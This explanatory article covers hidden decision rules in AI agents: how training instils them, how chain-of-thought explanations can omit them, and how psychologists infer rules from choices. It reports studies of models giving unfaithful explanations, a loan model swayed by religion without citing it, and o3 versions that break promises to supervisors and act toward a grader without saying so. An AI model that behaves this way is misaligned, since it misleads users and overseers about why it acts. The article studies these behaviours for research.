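# Detecting simple decision rules that AI agents follow but never state

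## What is an unstated decision rule?

An unstated decision rule is a procedure that an AI agent follows when making choices but leaves out when explaining them. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as browsing a shop and placing an order. Agents often explain their choices, but an explanation can be relevant and accurate in every detail and still omit what determined the choice. Research on detecting these rules draws on the psychology of human choice, which supplied most of the vocabulary, and on newer tests of whether a model's explanations match its behaviour.

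### Two kettles

Suppose a buyer asks an agent to order a kettle, and the shop stocks two. Both have a steel body and hold 1.7 litres. They differ as follows:

| | Kettle A | Kettle B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 4.7 stars | 4.5 stars |
| Price | $45 | $32 |
| Return policy | 14 days | 60 days |

A decision rule is any procedure for choosing among the options. Rating, price and return policy are *cues*, features of an option that a decision rule can use. A *heuristic* is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information.

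*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed a heuristic called *take-the-best*, which checks cues in a fixed order and chooses using the first one that separates the options. In the version that Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) coded in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, the order runs from the most reliable cue to the least, and the chooser guesses if every cue ties. Suppose the agent's order is rating, then price, then returns. The ratings differ by only 0.2 of a star, but take-the-best ignores the size of a difference, so the agent buys Kettle A without checking price or returns.

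*Tallying* counts the cues on which each option wins and weights them equally. Kettle B wins on price and returns, while Kettle A wins only on rating, so an agent that tallies buys Kettle B.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and picks the higher total. For simplicity, score a kettle 1 on each cue where it is the better of the two and 0 where it is the worse, and let the weights be 5 for rating, 4 for price and 3 for returns. Kettle A gets 5 and Kettle B gets 4 + 3 = 7, so the agent buys Kettle B. (A finer scoring could also take in how much cheaper Kettle B is. Take-the-best and tallying both throw that information away.)

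Now suppose the agent follows take-the-best, orders Kettle A and writes: "Kettle A is a dependable choice for everyday use. The steel body will last, and 1.7 litres is enough for a family." Nothing in this is false, but Kettle B has the same steel body and capacity, so neither fact can have favoured Kettle A. The explanation doesn't mention the rating, so a buyer who reads it won't learn that the rating alone decided the purchase.

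### Where the choice and the explanation come from

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the training adjusts the parameters. If the model has a rule for choosing kettles, that rule is somewhere in the parameters, and nobody had to write it.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more targeted set of examples, such as records of past purchases. In reinforcement learning, the model tries an answer or an action and receives a score, called a reward, and the training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser and run it in a loop in which it reads a page, outputs an action and receives the result.

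*Stated reasoning* is the text a model writes before or with its answer to explain it. It includes the *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps written before the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model may write these steps because the user tells it to think step by step or because its training encouraged it to. The steps often improve the answer, for instance in mathematics. But the model generates its reasoning as it generates any other text, so nothing guarantees that the reasoning reports the computation behind the choice, even if it looks like a record of that computation.

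### Predicting, causing and stating

Three claims about a rule are easy to confuse: that it predicts an agent's choices, that it causes them, and that the agent states it. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished rules that predict behavior from rules that cause it. He imagined two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of every boy, but each *guides* only the boys who learned from it.

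For a cruder example, suppose the kettle shop lists its products from highest to lowest rating, and the agent always buys the first one. "Take the higher-rated product" then predicts all thousand purchases, even though the agent never uses the ratings. If the shop moved Kettle B to the top, the agent would buy it whatever its rating.

A factor can also cause choices yet be nearly useless for predicting them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models loan applications in two versions that differed in a single attribute. When the attribute was religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 applications. An effect this small hardly helps predict the decision on a particular application. But it is far too regular to be chance, so the affiliation changed the decision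 in some cases. In one pair with identical finances, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. In the kettle example, a similar effect would be a long return period that changes the choice in one purchase out of twenty-five.

An agent can state a rule it doesn't follow. It can write "I compare ratings first and look at the price only if they tie", which is almost exactly take-the-best, and then buy the cheaper kettle every time. The agent in the sorted shop can write "I chose the higher-rated kettle", which describes the purchase correctly but misstates why the agent made it.

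The remaining case is the agent that followed take-the-best but wrote about steel bodies. A rule predicted and caused its choices, but the agent never mentioned it. Quine was suspicious of this kind of case. For him, a rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. He attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky a belief in an intermediate kind of rule, which speakers heed but cannot state. He asked what evidence could show that a speaker heeds one such rule rather than another that produces all the same sentences.

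A weighted sum can make the same choices as a simpler rule. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of human choice that raises the weights in a weighted sum to some power. A power near zero gives tallying, a power of one gives the ordinary weighted sum, and a large power gives the behaviour of take-the-best. For example, the kettle weights of 5, 4 and 3 all become 1 when raised to the power zero, which is tallying. Cubed, they become 125, 64 and 27. Rating then outweighs price and returns together (125 against 91), and price outweighs returns. With the simple scoring above, the weighted sum therefore picks the same kettle as take-the-best from any pair the shop could offer, so no record of purchases, however long, can distinguish the two rules.

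Quine himself suggested that any difference must show up in some other observable disposition, and sometimes it does. *One-Reason Decision Making* (2008) describes take-the-best as a procedure for searching as well as choosing, in which the agent looks up the most reliable cue and stops if it separates the options. If each cue were on a separate page, an agent that followed this procedure literally would never open the page on returns for our two kettles, while an agent that computed the sum would open every page. A language model that receives the whole listing at once leaves no such record, so the evidence would have to come from inside the network. If that search also found no difference, it is hard to see what would be left to disagree about. Most rival rules don't match so perfectly, though. "Buy the higher-rated product" and "buy the product at the top" lead to different purchases once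 the higher-rated product is moved down the page, and with an AI agent anyone can make that change and run the same purchase again.

### When is an explanation unfaithful?

Researchers usually use the term *faithfulness* to discuss the gap between a model's stated reasons and the causes of its choices. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses the common definition, taken from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg, that an explanation is faithful if it aligns with the model's true reasoning process. An *unfaithful explanation* is stated reasoning that misreports or omits what caused the choice.

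Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements, which the kettle explanation makes easier to grasp:

- *Causal relevance.* Each step has to make a difference. If someone changes "steel body" to "plastic body" in the reasoning and the agent still orders Kettle A, that step did no work.
- *Causal dependence.* The conclusion has to depend on the reasoning, and not on something else that the reasoning merely dresses up.
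- *Completeness.* The reasoning has to disclose every critical cause. Here the rating is missing.
- *Soundness.* The steps should follow proper standards of reasoning. This one fits less well with the rest, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately, as Barez and colleagues themselves concede.

A faithful explanation doesn't have to recount every internal computation, only the parts that mattered. So "Kettle A has the higher rating" would be a faithful explanation of the purchase, while the longer one that looks more helpful would not.

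People disagree about how complete an account of a decision must be. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any account in ordinary language must compress what happens in a network, so a missing factor may show only that the account is incomplete. Suppose the 4.7-star rating leads the model to write "a dependable choice", and that phrase makes it more likely to choose Kettle A. The reasoning then carries the rating's influence without naming it. Similarly, when Zaman and Srivastava planted hints in quiz questions, they found that reasoning that never mentioned the hint could still transmit part of its effect on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which the prompt influences the answer through a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning.

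The distinction matters for judging how much the written reasoning influences the agent's decisions. It doesn't help identify the agent's rule, which is missing from both texts and so counts as unstated in both cases.

An agent can mention a cue without stating the rule it follows. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as *verbalized* only if the model cites it as a reason, so an agent that only includes star ratings in a summary of both listings has not verbalized the rating. A factor still counts as unverbalized if the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. In the loan example, the model cited religion in 12.4% of those cases. An agent that bought on rating alone could also write "I weighed rating, price and return policy" after every purchase, citing all three cues as reasons without revealing that only the rating mattered.

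### Omission without deception

An agent that doesn't state its rule may be concealing it, but it can also leave the rule out without intending to mislead. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the way the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, the researchers found ordinary addition alongside something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The simplest interpretation is that the model gave the usual explanation of addition because it had no accurate account of its own method.

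The addition was also correct, and an unstated rule for buying kettles can be a good one too. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) define heuristics as processes, "conscious or unconscious", that ignore part of the information. They argue that how well a heuristic performs under uncertainty has to be tested case by case, whereas the classical view held that saving effort this way always reduces accuracy. If ratings are a good guide to kettles and the return policies hardly matter, a buyer who learned that the rule was "take the higher-rated one" might be entirely happy with it.

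An unstated factor is not necessarily unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, without judging whether the shift is improper. In their hiring test, one model favoured candidates with better Spanish, which could be sensible or arbitrary depending on the job.

### Why the omission matters

Someone who delegates a decision needs to know what the agent will do next time, whether or not its rule is a good one. An agent that follows take-the-best with rating first will buy Kettle A at $45 and also at $450. A seller who works this out can raise the price freely or pay for a few glowing reviews. The buyer has read only about steel bodies, so they have no reason to expect either tactic.

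So far, people spend little money through AI shopping agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Some retailers, including Amazon, block shopping agents, as *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (Marketplace, 2026) reports. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a figure from the payment company Stripe of $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments over the same period a year earlier. The kettle is a convenient example because the stakes are low, but an agent that screens job applicants or loan requests can omit its rule in the same way.

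People who check agents have a related problem, because they often do it by reading the agent's reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and estimated that 217 of them relied on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation, either for a central method or for a safety argument. They also cite tests in which two models acknowledged a planted hint only about 25% and 39% of the time. A reviewer who read a hundred of the kettle agent's explanations would find a sensible paragraph about steel and capacity in each, and might well approve them all. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the gap between the stated reasoning and how the model decided undermines this kind of oversight whether or not anyone meant to hide anything.

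An unstated rule also leads people to correct the wrong thing. A buyer who dislikes the purchase and believes the agent's explanation will tell the agent that a steel body is not important. The agent can follow that instruction, give a different reason, and order Kettle A again.

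## How does training give a model a decision rule that nobody wrote down?

Training adjusts a model's parameters according to how well its outputs score, so it can reinforce any internal procedure that produces high-scoring outputs, including one the developers never thought of. For example, if the higher-rated kettle is usually the right answer in the training examples, a model can score well by choosing the kettle with the higher rating, even if ratings have nothing to do with what makes a kettle good.

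### Why simple cues win

Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 pairs of kettles, each labeled with the kettle that made its buyer happier. A buyer's happiness depends on a mix of noise, build quality and price, which a careful reader could work out from the full descriptions. But in 900 of the pairs, the happier buyer also had the higher-rated kettle.

At first the model chooses at random. After each batch of examples, the training procedure calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts it in that direction. The model learns to use the rating before the mixture. The rating is a single number in a fixed place on the page, so small changes to a few parameters are enough to make the choice depend on it, and 900 examples favor those changes. Using the mixture requires many parameters to change together, and early in training few of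 those changes help by themselves.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes two properties that together determine which features a model uses. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer, and *availability* is how easily the model can extract it from the input. A model can therefore learn a rule because its feature is easy to extract, even if a more predictive rule exists. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a result of this kind for one simple mathematical model.

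The model can stop using the shortcut as training continues. Once it gets the 900 easy pairs right with confidence, they produce almost no error and barely change the model further, so the 100 exceptions supply most of the training signal. *When Data Imbalance Helps* argues that in capable models this can be enough to overcome the preference for simple features. If the training data has no exceptions, though, nothing in it corrects the model's reliance on the rating.

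Neural networks tend to exploit surface regularities instead of learning the intended task. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits Geirhos and colleagues (2020) with naming this *shortcut learning*. McCoy and colleagues (2019) had already found a clear case in language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, a language model of the time, relied on cues such as whether the two sentences shared their words. That cue fails on "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", which share all their words although neither follows from the other.

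*Epistemic Regret Minimization* also argues that training a model to predict text can't separate a cue that accompanies the right answer from one that produces it, because both adjust the model in the same way. Training on our kettle data can't determine whether good ratings make buyers happy or merely accompany quiet kettles.

### The training problems can determine the rule

Models don't always rely on a simple cue, and the structure of the training problems can determine whether a model uses one cue or several. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write thousands of small decision problems. They then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on these problems. They call the result ERMI (Ecologically Rational Meta-learned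 Inference). "Meta-learned" means that the network trains on many different tasks until it can pick up a new one from a few examples, without further changes to its parameters.

The researchers made three sets of about 7,000 tasks and trained a separate ERMI on each. In one set the attributes came in order of importance, in another they all correlated positively with the right answer, and in the third the instructions imposed neither pattern. They then tested each network on choices between two options with four attributes.

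To identify the strategy, they calculated how unevenly each network spread its weights over the attributes. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For *d* weights, it adds up the absolute differences between every weight and every other, and divides by 2*d* times the sum of the weights:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ)

Equal weights give a coefficient of 0. The kettle weights of 5, 4 and 3 differ by 1, 1 and 2. Counting each difference twice gives 8, and dividing that by 2 × 3 × 12 gives 0.11. If one attribute out of four had all the weight, the coefficient would be 0.75.

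| Training problems | Gini coefficient | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes ranked by importance | 0.34 | One cue |
| Attributes all positively related to the answer | 0.07 | Equal weights |
| Neither pattern imposed | 0.18 | Weighted combination |

The "one cue" network's Gini coefficient is well below 0.75, so the network gave the other attributes some weight. It might still have made similar choices to take-the-best. The cubed kettle weights (125, 64 and 27) make the same choices as take-the-best, and their Gini coefficient is only 0.30.

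Jagadish and colleagues didn't program any of these strategies into ERMI. When they changed the training problems, the strategy changed too, which is good evidence that the problems were the cause. (People in earlier experiments had also switched between these strategies, depending on what they knew about the attributes.) But ERMI is a small network that works on numbers, while a commercial language model learns from a vast mixture of text that nobody has sorted in this way.

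### Combining several heuristics

Language models can also rely on several simple cues at once, even where an exact method exists. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The exact method is to convert both to the same unit, which in logarithms means adding the difference between the numbers to the difference between the units. On a base-10 log scale, 110 is larger than 1.2 by 1.96, and a metre is larger than a centimetre by 2, so 1.2 m is larger than 110 cm by 0.04. The models did well when this margin was large and badly when it was close to zero.

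Sasaki and colleagues formally define a heuristic as a rule *f*, based on simple cues, that differs from the correct comparison rule *g* for at least one pair of quantities, so that f(q₁, q₂) ≠ g(q₁, q₂). "Pick the larger number" is a heuristic because it wrongly picks 110 cm. This definition is narrower than the psychologists' definition, which allows a heuristic to ignore information and still be right every time.

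They combine heuristics in a weighted sum:

A(q₁, q₂) = w₁c₁(q₁, q₂) + … + wₘcₘ(q₁, q₂)

One cue might favor the side with the larger number, and another the side with the larger unit. When both cues favor the same side, the model gets the right answer without converting units. When they conflict, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m, the answer depends on the weight of each cue.

Sasaki and colleagues tested how well different sets of cues predicted the strength of a model's preference for one answer. For close comparisons of metric lengths, the exact margin explained about 2% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference. Two crude cues, which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit, explained 76%. When the researchers replaced the parts of the model's internal activations that matched the number and unit differences, the answers tended to shift as the cues predicted, so the cues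 affect the answers as well as predicting them. The researchers say that their account doesn't uniquely identify the model's mechanism.

### Imitating human text

People wrote much of the text that a language model learns to predict. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tests how well three simple quantities account for these predictions: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. Across more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, the three together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words. This is a correlation, and it concerns words rather than purchases, but a model can evidently absorb many regularities that its training text never states, such as how often "kettle" follows "electric".

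Human text also contains the results of human shortcuts. In *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) distinguish two ways a model might come to use them. In *mimetic absorption*, the model picks up a shortcut from human data and applies it whether or not the situation calls for one. In *instrumental* use, it has learned to take shortcuts when resources are limited and to reason fully when it can.

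Mukherjee and Chang's evidence for mimetic absorption comes from the Linda problem. People who read a description of Linda that fits an activist tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The model they tested avoided the mistake in all 100 trials when they only changed Linda's name. But it made the mistake in 73% and 96% of trials on two sets of new problems, which asked about the author of a short paragraph. When asked why, it answered that the more specific option matched the paragraph more closely, which is a fair description of the shortcut.

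Mukherjee and Chang's evidence for instrumental use is a repeated reasoning game in which the model switched abruptly from full calculation to simple rules as the load grew. Both interpretations remain conjectures, because they observed a finished model and didn't vary its training. The Linda results also fit "mimetic" awkwardly, because the shortcut disappears on the familiar version of the problem and so isn't universal. They suggest that the model had memorised how to handle the famous case.

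### Learning from example choices

Records of choices can carry a rule more directly. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, in which a scripted player tries to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. A key normally opens the chest 80% of the time. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and only a hammer does. If locks change with probability *v*, then after *k* failures with the key the probability that this one has changed is

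π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

The scripted player switched to the hammer with exactly this probability. For a lock that changes 5% of the time, the probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The trained models assigned the hammer probabilities of 22% and 56%. They had learned the player's policy from its moves, without seeing the formula.

Developers can also give an existing model an unwritten decision rule by fine-tuning it on past choices. Researchers have taught language models randomly chosen attribute weights this way.

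### Reward for the final answer

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then continued the training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models only for escaping the room. After one failure with the key, the probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, when switching is the better choice, it rose from 56% to 77%. The models had moved from hedging to something closer to "switch after the second failure".

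In their method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces those that do better than the group's average. It therefore can't reinforce an action that no attempt uses. When the example games showed the hammer in at most one of 232 relevant decisions, the model didn't learn to switch in any of 90 training runs. With four to eight times as much training at the one-in-232 level, it learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs. The learned behavior was fairly general. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

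Reward can also strengthen a rule that the developers didn't intend to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time in training had almost no effect. A likely reason is that a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so only the more accurate suggestions helped a model that was bad at arithmetic.

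Soubki and colleagues describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can identify from the response itself, the equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* measures the trait in a response, *ω* is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability, and ΔT is the change in the trait's average level. Suppose half of the responses follow the suggestion, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and the probability of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of responses that follow the suggestion rises from 50% to 60%. The change depends on how the trait correlates with the reward, whether or not the trait caused the reward.

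Checking only the final answer misses many invalid methods. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of leading models' correct answers to hard science problems came from invalid shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking that it was plausible. They studied tests, not training, but training that rewards correct answers would reward those shortcuts too.

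A broader rule, doing whatever the grader (the automated process that marks a model's outputs) will score highly, would earn reward on almost any task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They looked for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents in which the two preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

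A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later model's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. This dependence often appeared in its chain of thought. But across the researchers' tests, the two versions reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without mentioning the grader.

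Højmark and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking. The trend fits this hypothesis, and they argue against several alternatives, such as later versions absorbing the documents better. But the trend was mixed on some coding tests, and it comes from a single training run, with no parallel run under a different reward to compare it with.

### Learning from another model's outputs

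Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that the student can acquire a teacher's preference from data unrelated to that preference, and called the effect *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a student on the numbers without showing it the instruction, and then ask it to name its favourite animal. In many cases, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

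The original explanation was that the teacher and student start from the same parameters, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific explanation, in which the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector.

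Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions it had trained with, but in only 12.9% when the instructions were blank.

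Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. They also found a far weaker effect between models with different starting parameters. Among students whose preference exceeded that of every comparison student, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 when they had different starting parameters and had seen their original training data in a different order. In the Pythia models they tested, random numbers chosen to match how often the teacher used each number produced 40–92% of the transfer. A person checking the data would not recognise a preference for elephants from slight differences in how often certain numbers appear.

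In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), student models trained on numbers acquired preferences among pictures, and the training could also change the words they used to explain their choices. But the students in these experiments picked up a liking for an animal or a face. We can only guess whether a rule such as take-the-best would pass from teacher to student in the same way.

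### Why the rule need not appear in words

Training adjusts a model using the next word, the recorded choice, the final answer or a teacher model's numerical outputs, so it never needs a sentence that describes the rule. Buying the higher-rated kettle and writing "I went by the rating" are separate outputs, and training can change one without the other. A model that learned how to choose from purchase records and how to explain its choices from product reviews could easily pick a kettle by its rating but give its steel body as the reason. If the reward depends only on the purchase, training does not correct the explanation.

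Establishing where a particular rule came from is much harder. Researchers need to change the training and see whether the rule changes, as Soubki and colleagues did when they varied the accuracy of the suggestions. This is practical with small models but expensive with large ones. For instance, the heuristics for comparing lengths might come from text in which people usually measure bigger things in bigger units. Testing this would require training a model on text without that pattern, but Sasaki and colleagues studied only models that had already been trained.

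## How can a rule be inferred from choices alone?

Psychologists and economists infer a decision rule by comparing a person's choices with those that several candidate rules predict. The same method works for an AI agent because it requires only the options and the agent's choices, not its stated reasoning. It identifies a rule that predicts the choices, but that rule may not be what causes them.

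Bröder and Schiffer published the standard method in 2003, and Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, describes and extends it. Psychologists call it *outcome-based strategy classification*. It has six steps:

1. List the candidate rules.
2. Work out which option each rule would choose in every choice problem, or item.
3. Assume that someone who follows a rule still makes occasional errors, at the same rate on every item, and estimate that rate.
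4. Calculate each rule's *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed choices if the person followed that rule with that error rate.
5. Penalise rules that are flexible enough to fit almost anything.
6. Pick the rule with the best score.

### Ten choices and two rules

In Glöckner's example, a person makes ten choices. Six match take-the-best, and eight match tallying, which he calls the equal-weight strategy. The best estimate of a rule's error rate is the share of choices that break it, which is 0.40 for take-the-best and 0.20 for tallying.

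If the error rate is ε, each choice that matches the rule has a probability of 1 − ε, and each choice that breaks it has a probability of ε. For *m* matches in *n* choices, the likelihood is therefore

L = (1 − ε)ᵐ × εⁿ⁻ᵐ

For take-the-best this gives 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0012. For tallying it gives 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. Both numbers are small because any particular series of ten choices is improbable. The rules are compared by the ratio of these numbers, which shows that the choices are about 5.6 times as probable under tallying.

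Glöckner gives likelihoods of 0.25 and 0.30, a ratio of only 1.2. Each figure includes a factor for the number of ways the matches could be spread over the ten choices, which is 210 for six matches and 45 for eight. But "exactly six choices match take-the-best" and "exactly eight choices match tallying" are different events, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't compare the two rules on the same data. His general formula avoids this problem by counting the matches separately for each type of item. The number of ways is then the same for every rule and cancels out.

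Glöckner cites a convention that treats a ratio above 3 as moderate evidence, so 5.6 looks respectable. He also advises researchers to include guessing as a candidate, and here that changes the picture. A coin would produce these ten choices with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010, which is almost as high as the figure for take-the-best. The usual penalty for flexibility is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

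BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

Here *p* is the number of quantities that the researcher has to estimate from the data, and the lowest score is best. Take-the-best and tallying each have one such quantity, the error rate, and guessing has none. Tallying scores 12.3, guessing 13.9 and take-the-best 15.8, so tallying wins narrowly and take-the-best does worse than guessing. Ten choices are too few to tell the rules apart reliably, and Glöckner's simulations use 60 or 120.

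### Why counting matches can mislead

The likelihoods are useful because counting matches is unreliable when a rule predicts a guess on some items. In this example, counting would also have picked tallying.

Suppose an agent tallies without error and buys 20 kettles, choosing each from a pair. In ten of the pairs, the higher-rated kettle also wins on more cues, so tallying and take-the-best agree. In the other ten, the higher-rated kettle costs more and the return policies are the same. Each kettle wins on one cue, so the agent guesses, and by luck it buys the higher-rated kettle six of the ten times.

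Take-the-best matches 16 of these 20 purchases. Tallying matches ten and guesses on the other ten, so it scores 15 if we give it half a point for each guess. If we went by these scores, we would conclude that the agent follows take-the-best.

The likelihoods instead favor tallying. With an error rate of 0.2, take-the-best has a likelihood of 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.000045. Tallying makes no errors on the first ten pairs and guesses on the other ten with a probability of one half each, so its likelihood is 0.5¹⁰, about 22 times higher. Take-the-best does badly because all four of its errors fall in the same ten pairs, and an agent following it would have no reason to err on only one kind of pair.

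Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, describe this as a failure to separate random error from systematic error. Their example is the recognition heuristic, which picks the option a person has heard of, such as when judging which of two cities is larger. It often matches more than 80% of people's choices. If the remaining choices were random errors, the match rate would be about the same for every kind of item. In fact, people tend to follow the heuristic when it gives the right answer and depart from it when it gives the wrong one, which a single overall percentage doesn't show. They must therefore be using other knowledge too.

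### Choosing pairs that separate the rules

A *diagnostic item* is a choice problem on which two candidate rules recommend different options. Without diagnostic items, more data doesn't help tell the rules apart. The table lists five pairs of kettles and the option each rule recommends. The higher-rated kettle is always labelled A. Take-the-best checks rating, then price, then returns, and the weighted sum uses the earlier weights of 5, 4 and 3.

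| Pair | Better rating | Lower price | Longer returns | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A | A | A |
| 3 | A | Same | Same | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | B | B | A | B | B |
| 5 | A | B | Same | A | Guess | A |

Pairs 1 to 3 are a poor test because all three rules recommend Kettle A every time. Even after a thousand choices from these pairs, the three likelihoods would be identical. Ordinary purchase records may well consist mostly of pairs like these, for example if the sellers with the best ratings also tend to offer the best terms.

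Pair 4, our original pair, separates take-the-best from the other two rules. Pair 5 separates tallying from the weighted sum. Suppose the agent sees each pair 20 times, and buys Kettle B 18 times from pair 4 and Kettle A 17 times from pair 5. Take-the-best matches only 19 of the 40 purchases, no better than chance. The weighted sum matches 35. Its likelihood is about 200 times that of tallying, because tallying can't explain why the agent chose Kettle A so consistently from pair 5.

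A researcher who builds the pairs can also identify what causes a choice. If the agent switches kettles when only the return period changes, the return period caused the switch. The researcher couldn't establish this from purchase records alone, as in the earlier example of the sorted shop.

The candidate rules need exact definitions too, because two versions of a weighted sum can predict different choices. Glöckner has people choose between products on the recommendations of advisers who are right 80%, 70%, 60% and 55% of the time. Suppose the 80% adviser recommends one product, and the 70% and 55% advisers recommend the other. A weighted sum that uses these percentages as weights gives the second product the higher score, 1.25 to 0.80. But an adviser who is right half the time does no better than chance, so Glöckner subtracts 0.50 from each weight. The first product then scores higher,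 0.30 to 0.25.

Some rules produce the same choices on every possible item. For example, take-the-best always matches a weighted sum whose weights fall steeply enough. Glöckner points out that when studies use choices alone, the proportion of people they classify as using take-the-best or tallying is an upper limit, because some of those people may have used a weighted sum with suitable weights.

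### Finding the rules of a whole group

So far we have assumed a short list of rules and a single chooser. In *Are People Bayesian?*, the economists El-Gamal and Grether (1995) searched a much larger set of rules and worked out which rule each person in a group was using.

Their subjects were 257 students at four colleges and universities in California. The experimenters hid two bingo cages behind a screen. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. A draw from a third cage selected A or B, and the students knew the chance of A, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The experimenters then drew six balls from the selected cage, replacing the ball each time, and the students said which cage they thought the balls came from. Each student made between 14 and 21 such decisions and learned the answers only at the end.

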